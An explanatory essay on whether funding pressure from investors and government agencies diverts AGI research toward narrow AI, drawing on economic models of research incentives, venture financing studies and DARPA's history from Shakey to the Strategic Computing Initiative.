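# Commercial pressure and loss of focus in AGI research projects

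## The complaint: general AI projects turned aside by their funders

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do the range of cognitive work that people can. Narrow AI is a system built for one task or family of tasks, such as playing chess or transcribing speech. Governments, companies and private investors have paid for research toward general systems, but some of the researchers who took the money have complained that the funding pushed them into building narrow ones instead. A general system may take many years to build and earn little in the meantime, while a narrow one can win a customer in months.

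### What "general" means

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised it in the early 2000s, according to *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025). Voss recalls that the three meant a system that could learn any mental task a competent person could, and do so reliably. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as an autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

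Whether a project has lost focus depends partly on how the goal is defined. Under OpenAI's wording, a product that does paid office work better than staff already achieves a good part of the goal, and sales are a rough measure of progress. Voss's wording makes the test whether the system can learn the next task, and a product that does one job superbly may be no evidence of that ability.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable by defining it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems out of 100% across ten equally weighted abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which is close to the ability Voss cares about most.

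In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of the company's new model GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. Part of the confusion comes from treating generality and capability as a single scale. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, whereas the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

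Some people think general AI is the wrong goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and that AI should specialise. If that is right, the field should have been doing the narrow work that AGI researchers resent all along. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the digital health company Lirio, makes the opposite complaint to those researchers. Goldman quotes him as saying that people who promote AGI "draw resources away from more concrete applications".

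### Years of cost and little to sell

*Financing Innovation* (Kerr and Nanda, 2014) gives four reasons why research of any kind is hard to finance. Nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance or assign probabilities to them, and often the only way to find out whether an approach works is to fund it. Returns are extremely skewed, with a few successes bringing in most of the profit. The researchers may know more about the project's prospects than its funders do. And much of what a research firm owns is knowledge in its employees' heads, which it loses if they leave.

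All of this applies strongly to AGI research, which is also slow. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, typically run for ten years. WIPO (2020), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that this limit makes them less likely to back start-ups that take longer to mature, including robotics firms.

Slowness alone need not put investors off. New drugs also take many years, yet biotech companies attract plenty of venture money because they can sell partial results. In Kerr and Nanda's example, a first experiment raises a project's chance of becoming a blockbuster drug from 0.1% to 5%, and a pharmaceutical company then buys the project for its portfolio. The sale works because the buyer can verify the science and a patent protects it. A partly built general intelligence is much harder to sell. With no accepted test, a buyer can't easily check whether a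 team's chance of success has risen that much, and the team has to show whatever its unfinished system happens to do well.

Investors cope with the uncertainty through staged financing: they pay in rounds, each depending on results shown since the last. Even professionals find it extremely difficult to judge a start-up early on, so the right to stop paying is valuable to them. But a sound project can then fail merely because money is scarce when it needs more. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2016) models this danger, showing how investors who expect a funding shortage later move toward less innovative firms now. A larger initial payment would protect the company, but the investor would give up some of the right to stop paying.

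How often a company must raise money depends on its runway, the time before its cash runs out. The NYU Entrepreneurial Institute's *The Runway Equation* (2025), a guide for founders, recommends raising enough for 18 to 24 months, since a round takes about six months to raise. Walker (2026), in *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down*, uses records from the share-management company Carta and finds that the median time from a start-up's seed round to its next, the Series A, was 1.9 years in late 2025, which is within that range. The NYU guide also tells founders to cut any expense that does not bring them closer to the milestone that will trigger the next round. This is sound advice for an ordinary software company, but it could lead a company trying to build AGI to cut its AGI research, unless the investors' milestone is also a step towards AGI.

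An invented company shows how large the effect can be. It has ten engineers, $6 million in cash and costs of $400,000 a month, so its money will last 15 months. If raising more takes six months, the founders must start by month nine, with a demo ready to show investors. If four engineers spend the preceding six months on the demo, that takes 24 of the 90 person-months of engineering time available in the first nine months, or about 27%, before any customer has asked for anything. This figure excludes the chief executive, who can expect to spend nearly all of several months meeting investors, according to the NYU guide.

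More cash would reduce the effect. With $9.6 million, the same company would have 24 months of runway and the demo would be due at month 18, so the same 24 person-months would be 13% of the 180 available by then. But the investors might well expect a better demo.

### The Narrow AI trap

The fullest statement of the complaint is *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), co-written by one of the people who popularised the term AGI. It begins with the founders of the field, who in the 1950s wanted machines that could think, learn and reason as people do. This proved far harder than they expected, and over the decades their successors turned to solving one type of problem at a time. Voss and Jovanović argue that, in the process, the field came to rely on what they call external intelligence, where a programmer or data scientist works out how to solve a problem and builds the solution,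 and the system carries it out. A system with internal intelligence would acquire its own knowledge and skills, keep learning and adapt when circumstances changed.

Their answer to the question in the title is that nobody has yet combined the right theory with enough funding. Out of tens of thousands of AI researchers, they say, only a tiny number work directly on AGI. They add that even projects dedicated to AGI seldom have an explicit theory of what it requires. Most of the leading experts come from statistics, mathematics or formal logic, which the authors think makes it nearly impossible for these experts to see the problem as one about cognition.

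Incentives are another part of the complaint. Academics need to publish, and companies need an impressive demo, or a program that beats people at some game, to secure more funding. Nearly everyone tries to beat the existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) rather than change them. Voss and Jovanović think benchmarks do damage in two ways. They draw effort toward small gains on known tasks, since it is easier to work on something you know how to improve. They also put young general systems at a disadvantage, because a system that has only begun to learn will lose to a specialised one on the specialised system's own test, and an investor who compared the scores would back the wrong system.

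A team with good theory, good people, money and suitable benchmarks could still fall into what the paper calls the Narrow AI trap. People want to show as much progress as possible in the shortest time, and the quickest way to get a given result is usually to put their own understanding of the task into the program. For example, a bank might want a telephone assistant for customers who have lost their cards. An engineer might write out the steps in two weeks. Getting a system to learn them from the bank's manuals might take a year, and the first version would probably be worse. At the demo, the two could look identical to the bank, though only the second could go on to learn about mortgages. Voss, who has sold telephone automation himself, said in an interview for Emerj's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* that "there are tremendous commercial pressures to make your AI narrow".

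Much of this argument is about something other than money. Publishing habits, researchers' training and impatience would persist even in a laboratory with unlimited funds. The paper also gives no count to support its "tiny number", and it doesn't follow any project to see whether an investor's demand changed the work. Voss is an experienced practitioner with a commercial interest in the subject. He works at the AI company AIGO.ai, and the paper recommends a cognitive architecture (a design meant to include all the structures a mind needs) that he and Jovanović, of Singidunum University in Belgrade, set out in a companion paper. They also call it extremely unlikely that language models, the main rival approach, would grow into AGI with minor enhancements.

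People with other interests have made similar complaints. Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer design behind almost all current language models, told a conference in October 2025 that record funding had narrowed AI research. VentureBeat reported that he blamed pressure from investors for returns and crowding in the field, where a researcher doing standard work now has to assume that three or four other groups are doing much the same. Jones, too, has a company to promote, Sakana AI in Tokyo, which attracts staff by offering them freedom to explore.

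### Telling diversion from its look-alikes

Voss and Jovanović propose counting a piece of work as AGI research only if it is an identified part of a detailed plan for getting all the way to AGI. They say that hardly any work in the field meets this standard, and that research on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, does not.

An outsider who has the plan can apply this test, but the test assumes that the plan is correct. A laboratory could follow a detailed plan for ten years, pass the test throughout, and have been wrong from the start. Work that belongs to no plan can also turn out to matter a great deal. Jones recalls that the transformer grew out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard scribbles at Google, with no pressure from management and, at first, no good idea. That work does not seem to have been a step in anyone's plan, yet the models that Brockman and Huang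 had in mind in 2026 descend from the transformer. Google was a large public company at the time, so the freedom that Jones misses was available inside a business.

A more modest version of the test takes a project's core problem to be whatever the project says it exists to solve, whether that is building general intelligence or making it safe. Work is then diversion if people do it because a funder or the market wants it and the project's own plan would not have included it. Applying this test does not require knowing the true route to AGI, but it does require knowing what the plan was before the money arrived, because founders can rewrite a plan to suit an investor and later claim that they never left it. In the invented company, if the original plan already included the demo, none of the 24 person-months was diversion.

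From outside, two other things look much like diversion by funders. Even without a funder involved, people may pursue a side problem because it is interesting or easy to make progress on, though solving the core problem doesn't require it. Teams also sometimes change their plans for a good reason, because the old approach failed or they found a better one. Kerr and Nanda stress that successful experimentation depends on being able to abandon what is not working, so it would be worrying if a project never changed course.

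Imagine a laboratory founded to build a general learning system, which then spends a year teaching a program to play one video game. If an investor wanted a public victory before the next round, the year was diversion. If the engineers simply liked the game, it was a side problem. If they had found that their learning method failed in the physical world, and that games were a cheap place to find out why, they had changed the plan and were probably right to. The press release would read the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, one has to ask four questions of the project:

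1. What did it call its core problem? Founding documents and early papers are better evidence than what the founders said once they knew how things had turned out.
2. What did its funders require? A contract that names a deliverable is a requirement. A founder's guess at what investors would like is weaker evidence, although it can move just as many engineers.
3. How much work moved as a result? The natural units are person-months and shares of computing power. Few projects publish either.
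4. Does money best explain the outcome, or does something else, such as a wrong theory, computers that were too slow, or a quarrel among the founders?

The fourth question is what would have happened without the pressure. A project can't be rerun to find out, so the nearest substitute is to compare it with projects that had similar aims and more patient funders, and with projects that stalled even though nobody pressed them for a product.

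## How the terms of funding change what researchers work on

A funder can turn a laboratory away from its core problem without asking it to. Paying for one kind of result and not another may be enough, as may wanting the money back by a certain year. Economists have worked out how such terms should affect research and tested some of the predictions in studies of biologists and young technology companies. None of the tests concerns AGI, but several compare similar people or firms under different terms.

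### Rewarding the work that shows

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer wants two kinds of work from one person but can measure only one. A bonus for the measured work makes the person try harder at it, but also draws their attention away from the other kind.

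Suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The employer needs a demo, which investors can score, and progress on a general learning method, which nobody can score. Suppose also that a week's value is the hours spent on the demo multiplied by the hours spent on the method. On a fixed salary, the employer can ask for 20 hours of each, which gives a value of 400. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the demo, the researcher has a reason to spend all 40 hours on it, which reduces the week's value to zero.

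Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured work is essential in this way, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. They use the result to explain why homeowners seldom write penalties for lateness into remodelling contracts, although commercial clients often do. Commercial clients can specify and check the quality of the building, but homeowners mostly can't, so a penalty would lead their builder to skimp on quality to finish on time.

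A milestone that a start-up must reach to get its next round of funding is a stronger incentive than a bonus, because the company may close without the money. But the example is extreme, since the researcher in it doesn't care which task to do, and people who found AGI companies usually care a great deal. It also assumes that an hour spent on one task is lost to the other. In the more general version of the model, work on one task can make the other easier, so that rewarding the measured task raises effort on both. The same theory can therefore support either side of the argument about commercial pressure. The investor's milestone helps if the demo is part of an on-path product, meaning one whose development also advances the core problem, but hurts if the demo only competes for the same engineers.

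Ownership also affects how people respond to short-term rewards. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus based on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because franchisees also own the restaurant's future value, so they won't damage it to increase this month's sales. A founder with a large shareholding is in a similar position, as long as the company survives until the research is worth something. For employees without such a stake, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports splitting the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for strong performance pay and another does the rest on a salary.

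### Freedom early, direction late

A fixed salary does not determine who chooses the work. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, model a line of research as a chain of stages, all of which must succeed before there is anything to sell. At each stage, a researcher studies the idea produced by the previous stage. With probability α, the researcher then prefers to work on the useful line, which succeeds with probability p. Otherwise, the researcher prefers a side problem, which cannot advance the chain. Nobody knows which the researcher will prefer until the researcher has seen the idea.

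A university, in this model, is an institution that can credibly promise to leave the choice to the researcher. Someone with that promise will work for R, the wage they could earn in another profession. If success at this stage is worth V, the expected gain from freedom is:

αpV − R

A firm can insist on the useful line, so its chance of success is p whatever the researcher prefers. But anyone who joins the firm knows that, with probability 1 − α, they will have to do work they like less. If they dislike this as much as losing a sum z, they will ask for (1 − α)z on top of R. The expected gain from direction is:

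pV − R − (1 − α)z

Direction therefore pays better when (1 − α)pV > (1 − α)z, which simplifies to pV > z. That is, the expected prize must exceed the researcher's dislike of taking orders. How often researchers wander does not affect the choice, because more wandering raises the benefit and the cost of direction in the same proportion.

We can see how the answer changes along the chain by working backwards from the last stage. Suppose the finished product is worth $100 million, each stage succeeds half the time if someone works on it, and free researchers choose the useful line 60% of the time. Suppose also that z is $10 million and R is $1 million, so a firm must pay $5 million per stage. At any stage before the last, success is worth as much as the next stage under the better arrangement, so the 45 in the first row below becomes the value of success in the second.

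| Stages left | Value of success ($m) | Gain from freedom ($m) | Gain from direction ($m) | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 29 | 45 | Direction |
| 2 | 45 | 12.5 | 17.5 | Direction |
| 3 | 17.5 | 4.25 | 3.75 | Freedom |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.275 | −2.875 | Freedom |

Near the end of a project, directing researchers is worth the extra pay they require. A free researcher has only a 30% chance of completing the last stage, against 50% for a directed one, and the extra pay is trivial compared with the $100 million at stake. With four stages left, a firm would lose money by starting, but the research is still just worth doing if researchers are free. Aghion and colleagues prove that freedom may be best early and direction late, but never the other way round, even if some stages are much harder than others.

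In this example, a firm that directed all four stages would succeed 6.25% of the time, compared with 2.25% for the best arrangement, which combines two stages of freedom with two of direction. But directing all four would cost the firm about $3.1 million more than it could expect to earn, so it never begins. On this account, commercial control can end a promising line of research because directing it from such an early stage costs too much.

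### Why a firm can't just promise freedom

With three stages left, directing researchers raises expected revenue by $3.5 million but raises the wage by $4 million, so a firm would do $0.5 million better by offering freedom. But once a researcher has signed on at the lower wage, the manager can break the promise of freedom and gain the $3.5 million without paying the higher wage. The manager might, for example, buy laboratory equipment that suits only the useful line of research. Researchers foresee this and ask for the higher wage anyway. Aghion and colleagues suspect that universities can keep the promise because they are non-profit, and an administrator whose pay doesn't depend on the result has little reason to interfere.

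Some firms do allow freedom, and the paper mentions 3M and Google, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. To explain this, Aghion and colleagues add the assumption that managers must put in effort to learn enough about a project to direct it. On the figures in the table, the gain from stepping in grows from $3.5 million with three stages left to $9 million with two left and $20 million at the last stage, so few managers step in early and more do as the product gets closer. A company can thus begin much like a university and become steadily more directive as its research succeeds, even if its owners and their goals stay the same.

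In a version of the model where the number of researchers can vary, early commercial control also lowers the odds of success, because a firm that pays higher wages hires fewer people. In one eight-stage example from the paper, the chance of a product is 7.8% if universities do the first three stages and firms do the rest, but 4.4% if firms take over after the first stage. The size of this gap means little, because the example sets academic pay at zero, which lets universities hire without limit.

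The weak point of the theory is its assumption about how much researchers dislike direction. The paper's evidence is a 2004 study by Scott Stern of new biology PhDs with several job offers. It found that jobs paid roughly 20–30% less if they gave researchers some freedom or encouraged them to publish. In the paper's worked example, however, firms pay directed researchers five times the free wage. If the premium is 25% and everything else stays the same, direction does better than freedom at every stage worth funding, and a chain of five stages becomes worth starting. Freedom can sustain research that would end under direction only if the directed wage, multiplied by the probability that a free researcher chooses the useful line, exceeds the free wage. At a 25% premium, that probability must be above 80%.

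Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern's figure covers only people who would consider either kind of job, while some scientists wouldn't work in a firm at any salary. They add that directing researchers requires supervisors, who also need salaries. They also argue that wandering may be useful. If a side problem sometimes opens up new lines of research with an expected value of B, directing researchers is worthwhile only when pV > z + B. In the worked example, freedom would also be the better choice with two stages left if B were above $12.5 million. Firms would get none of this benefit if the new lines started too far from a product for them to pursue.

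The same reasoning applies when one idea can serve two projects, one of them two stages from a sale and the other five. The longer project may be more valuable when researchers choose their own work and accept low wages, but lose money at a firm's wages. A firm that owned the idea would then put everyone on the shorter project. At universities, some researchers would work on each. This is the model's closest result to the complaint that investors turn general AI into narrow products, and it holds even when investors are neither foolish nor impatient.

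The paper cites a study of 49 venture-backed companies by Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg as a hint that firms develop ideas narrowly. They followed each company from its first business plan until three years after it listed on the stock market, and only one changed its core line of business. This counts against the view that investors habitually push companies away from their plans, but every company in the sample did well enough to list, so the study could not include companies that changed direction and then failed.

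### Patient money in the life sciences

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, supports biologists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and leaves them free to experiment. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, have short review cycles and require applicants to define deliverables in advance. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used this contrast to test whether the terms of funding affect how adventurous scientists are.

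"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on funding like that of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The comparison group was weighted so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists. An HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also raised by 35% the number of papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited earlier work. Increases in both hits and failures are what one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks, and their papers also shifted toward new topics.

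HHMI didn't assign the appointments at random, and it may have spotted promise that the weighting missed. An appointment also brings money and prestige, so the 96% isn't the effect of patient funding alone. The recipients also had excellent records, and such people probably waste less of their freedom than most. The study is good evidence for giving them long-term funding with few conditions, but weaker evidence for giving it to an untried team with a theory of intelligence.

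### What changes when a company lists its shares

A company that holds an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, takes on thousands of new owners who watch its share price. AI companies such as Anthropic prepared to do this in 2026. Comparing a company's research before and after its IPO doesn't reveal much about the effect of going public, because companies tend to list just after a breakthrough. Their research would probably look worse over the next few years even if they stayed private.

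Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, got around this by comparing companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Withdrawal is not random either, so he used the stock market's movements in the two months after each filing. A fall in the NASDAQ index could lead some companies to withdraw, though others would have made the same decision in any market. Two companies that filed in the same year, one before a rise and the other before a fall, should not otherwise differ much in their research. An earlier draft, Bernstein (2011), describes a sample of 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew between 1985 and 2003. In the two months after filing, the NASDAQ rose by an average of 3% for the companies that listed and fell by an average of 6% for those that withdrew.

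One study found that going public cut the novelty of a company's own inventions by about 40% over the next five years, measured by how often later patents cited them. The number of patents didn't change, which suggests that companies did as much research as before but chose more conventional projects. Inventors were also about 18% more likely to leave a company that went public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%, according to Andrews (2013), a summary of the study for Stanford's business school.

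Newly public companies made up part of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other firms. Within five years, patents acquired with those firms made up almost a third of the companies' portfolios, and they were better than the patents the companies produced themselves. In *IPOs and Innovation*, Bernstein (2012) warns against concluding that listings harm innovation overall, since the prospect of an IPO may encourage people to start companies, and inventors who leave may found new ones. Society may therefore recover what the company loses, but a company with one core problem can't buy a solution that nobody else has found.

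It is less clear that shareholders' impatience caused the decline. Inventors who become rich overnight have less reason to stay, and a company with fresh capital may sensibly decide to sell what it has already invented. Bernstein's best evidence for pressure is that the drop was larger where the chief executive did not also chair the board and so had less protection from investors. That fits his suggestion that managers who worry about their jobs choose projects they can easily explain to the market. But this evidence can't rule out the other causes, because companies that give one person both roles may differ in other ways.

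Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, but Simone Wies and Christine Moorman found something similar when they studied more than 40,000 consumer product launches by 207 companies. Companies introduced more innovations after going public, but fewer of them were breakthroughs, according to *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), a news summary of their work.

### Ten-year funds and hot markets

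Most start-ups never reach the stock market, and their investors work within the ten-year life of a venture capital fund. Pension funds, universities and others commit money at the start. The fund's managers spend the first few years choosing companies, then have to sell the shares and return the proceeds. A start-up first funded in the fund's fourth year has about six years before the managers need to sell, though they may want to sell sooner. In a 2011 draft of *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf note that start-ups that list do so four to five years after their first funding on average, and that venture capitalists rely on such listings to raise their next fund.

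The time limit leaves managers in a hurry, but they are still willing to take risks. The draft cites an estimate that as many as 60% of venture investments return less than they cost, while about 10% make effectively all of the profit. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, when Yahoo! and AltaVista already dominated search, and sold its stake for 320 times as much. Investors hoping for returns like that can accept a small chance of success. A project that needs 15 years is harder for them to fund, however good its chances. They can still fund it if another investor will buy their shares in year ten, but that buyer will want evidence of progress, which again puts researchers under pressure to do measurable work.

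The pressure also depends on how much money is available. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) found that start-ups that first raised money in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that went public were worth more on the day they listed, and had more patents and more citations. This suggests that booms fund riskier companies, not just worse ones as people often say, because worse companies would do badly across the board.

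The 2011 draft covers 14,667 American start-ups that got their first funding between 1980 and 2004, of which 10% went public. The same investors backed riskier companies in booms than at other times, so the pattern didn't come only from inexperienced newcomers. The result also held when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the number of venture-backed IPOs about two to three years earlier to separate the effect of money from that of a wave of good ideas. Those IPOs would have brought more money into venture funds, but they had little to do with which new technologies were arriving when the start-ups were funded.

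Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in their work on financing risk that plentiful money makes experiments cheap, because an early investor can pay for a small test if others are likely to fund the next step. They also argue that extremely novel technologies may need a hot market to get started at all. But the boom may end before the experiment is finished. Webmind, a general AI company that operated from 1997 to 2001, raised its money in a hot market.

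This seems to conflict with Llion Jones's complaint that record funding has narrowed AI research. Both could be true, because the study measures how novel each company's patents are, not how much the companies differ from one another. Fifty start-ups might each be more daring than a software firm founded in a recession and still all be pursuing the same idea.

### How much of this applies to AI

The academic-freedom model fits a biologist at a bench better than a laboratory training large AI systems. Its only cost is wages, and freedom helps by lowering them. Suppose each stage in the worked example also required $5 million of computing, whoever was in charge. The last two stages would still be worth funding, and direction would be better at both, with gains of $40 million and $10 million. With three stages left, the project would lose $3 million under freedom and $5 million under direction,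 so nobody would start it. Expensive computing therefore rules out the early stages, where freedom had been the better choice, unless researchers can do them on small machines. That would make patient funding matter most for AI ideas that are cheap to test, and it would leave projects that need huge computers dependent on someone who expects a large return soon.

Patent citations are a poor measure of progress in AI, where researchers often publish their ideas as papers or keep them secret. Bernstein's sample includes many software and electronics firms, so many of his findings may carry over to AI, especially the loss of inventors. But his method measures the effect of going public only for companies whose listing depended on two months of stock prices. It doesn't cover companies in such demand that they would list in almost any market, as the largest AI companies might. Also, 95 of the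 323 withdrawn listings in his sample came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst.

A larger problem is that Aghion and colleagues assume everyone knows how many stages remain. A drug company has some idea, since it knows which trials a drug must pass, but in AGI research people disagree about the number. Someone who thinks the known methods need only more data and better engineering believes the work is at or near the last stage, and according to the model should welcome a demanding owner. Researchers should instead be left alone if, as others think, the field still lacks a theory of how minds learn and is several stages back. Two people could therefore accept the model and still disagree about whether an investor who insisted on a product would save or end the project.

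## Government programmes, expert systems and Cyc, from 1969

In the 1970s, before private investors put much money into AI, American researchers in the field were complaining about the demands of their funder, the Department of Defense. The department funded them mostly through the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which in 1962 opened a computing office that went on to pay for most AI research in the country. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of US government support for computing, the office's early directors described the subject so broadly that the leading researchers felt free from having to pursue immediate applications for ten years or more. One project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

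### The Mansfield Amendment

The funding terms tightened in 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the office's new director, gave AI its own line in the budget and then had to justify it to the department, the administration and Congress. Many Americans were worried about the military's influence on university science during the Vietnam War, and in November Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. It limited the department's basic research to work with "direct and apparent" utility for a specific military function or operation.

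DARPA kept paying MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University almost as much as before, but it asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Some of the adjustment happened only on paper. According to *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, the brochures that defence agencies sent to universities didn't ask applicants how their research was relevant to the military, but agency officials commonly used separate written statements to screen projects for relevance. The same project could therefore have a scientific description and a military one without any change to the research.

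### Shakey

The work did change at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in California. Charles Rosen proposed an intelligent mobile robot there in 1964, and ARPA agreed to fund it in 1966, according to DARPA's *Shakey the Robot*. The project had a military purpose from the start. SRI's stated aim was to develop machines that could gather information in a hostile environment, though it did not have to deliver one that soldiers could use.

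The result was Shakey, named for the way it shook as it moved. It carried a camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing things, and a radio link connected it to its host computer (Engadget, 2014). By 1972 it could find its way through a set of rooms, plan a task and rearrange simple objects. Its planning program, STRIPS, stored each action with the conditions it required and the changes it caused. To push a box into the next room, for instance, the robot had to be beside the box, which might first require going through a door. The planner searched for a sequence in which each action made the next one possible. The same program could plan tasks that didn't involve boxes if it was given descriptions of other actions.

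The project ended in 1972, and SRI didn't build another mobile robot until Flakey in 1984. Its AI group continued to work on other subjects, including speech, for which it had already joined a DARPA programme. The National Research Council attributes SRI's difficulties to a change in DARPA's expectations. It says DARPA moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission, which hurt SRI badly because SRI had committed so much to robots.

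People often connect this change with the British mathematician James Lighthill's sceptical 1973 survey of AI. Lighthill was especially harsh about robotics, and his report led the Department of Defense to set up its own review panel. The report came too late to end Shakey, which had stopped the year before, but it may help to explain why SRI went so long without a successor. The computer scientist Saul Amarel, however, maintained that the report had no effect in the United States.

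On the four questions, Shakey is a fairly clear case of diversion. SRI was working on a stated problem, its funder's priorities changed, and the line of research stopped. It is less clear how far a second Shakey would have got on the computers of the 1970s. The gap also made the work harder for later researchers to learn from, which funding figures don't show. When Nilsson (1984) reprinted the project's technical reports, in a volume also called *Shakey the Robot*, he explained that much of the information a robotics researcher might want was only in documents that were hard to get.

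### A speech programme with numerical targets

The speech programme that SRI joined was Roberts's idea. He began it in 1971 against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. By Roberts's account, the committee's chairman thought it impossible to make a computer understand human speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended aiming for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for another five.

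At the end of the first five years, Carnegie Mellon and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated their systems. Nobody tested the system SRI had built with another contractor. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. No one can be certain, because the programme had begun without fully settling how to test the systems, and some of DARPA's own managers believed it had failed. The agency cancelled the second five years.

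J.C.R. Licklider, who had run the computing office in the 1960s and helped to set the target, later said that the project met its main objectives but didn't produce "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". The researchers had been working toward a numerical target, but the people deciding on their funding apparently wanted something else. In 1985 the AI researcher Mark Stefik drew the broader lesson that it is dangerous to impose short-term goals on an immature field.

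After DARPA withdrew, companies continued speech recognition research, and they were not always less patient than the researchers. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker had used statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another, instead of rules of grammar and meaning. They took this method to IBM in 1975, where their program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. IBM was content to continue the research, but the Bakers grew impatient and left in 1979 to sell simpler systems sooner.

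In 1982 the Bakers founded Dragon Systems, which survived on custom projects, government contracts and products that worked only if the speaker paused between words. These lesser products helped to pay for work on the harder problem of transcribing continuous speech, which the company solved in 1997 when it released a program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The problem was narrow, however, and the Bakers could tell from year to year whether they were getting closer.

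DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, and this time it agreed the tests with the researchers in advance. Annual evaluations on common material attracted groups from several countries, and every participant quickly adopted whatever had worked best. The National Research Council credits these evaluations with moving good techniques into products, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches. Voss and Jovanović make the same complaint about benchmarks.

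### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The speech work resumed as part of a much larger programme. DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. Some of the money was for general abilities such as vision, speech and reasoning, and for the computers to run them. The programme also had three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy.

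The applications were partly meant to win political support for the programme. Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office, was the programme's intellectual leader, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, secured its approval in Washington. Cooper wanted the applications to show politicians what they were paying for and to steer the research in a direction he could explain to them, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

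New purchasing rules also made informal funding harder. In the 1960s and 1970s, a programme manager could contact researchers and ask for a proposal. By the mid-1980s, agencies had to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and wait for bids. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in a history of the initiative quoted by the Good Science Project, argue that this rule and a new law on competition in contracting transformed how the office worked.

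The National Research Council's tables make it possible to separate the initiative from the rest of federal spending on AI research:

| $ million | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 73 |
| Applied research within Strategic Computing | 49 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |
| Basic research as a share of the total | 42% | 31% |

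Over the five years the initiative spent about $435 million on AI, all of it budgeted as applied research. Basic research's share of the total fell, but its budget almost doubled. It seems doubtful that Congress would have paid for more basic research without the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, given how Cooper had to sell the programme, so the initiative probably didn't take money from fundamental work. The figures depend on how officials classified each project, and the National Research Council calls the categories somewhat arbitrary.

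Strategic Computing's money went to different people, with about 60% going to industry. More than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. The contractors had difficulty meeting the milestones of the big demonstration projects, sometimes because the AI didn't work well enough and sometimes because they couldn't fit it into a larger system. They had deadlines for things nobody yet knew how to do, whereas the Apollo programme's engineers, who also had ambitious deadlines, could draw on established science. Official interest in high-performance computing later moved from AI to problems such as weather prediction.

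### Expert systems leave the university

The initiative also attracted venture capital, much of which went to companies selling expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from specialists. The best-known early examples came from Stanford. DENDRAL, begun in 1965 by Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan, worked out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. MYCIN, begun in 1972, helped doctors diagnose blood infections.

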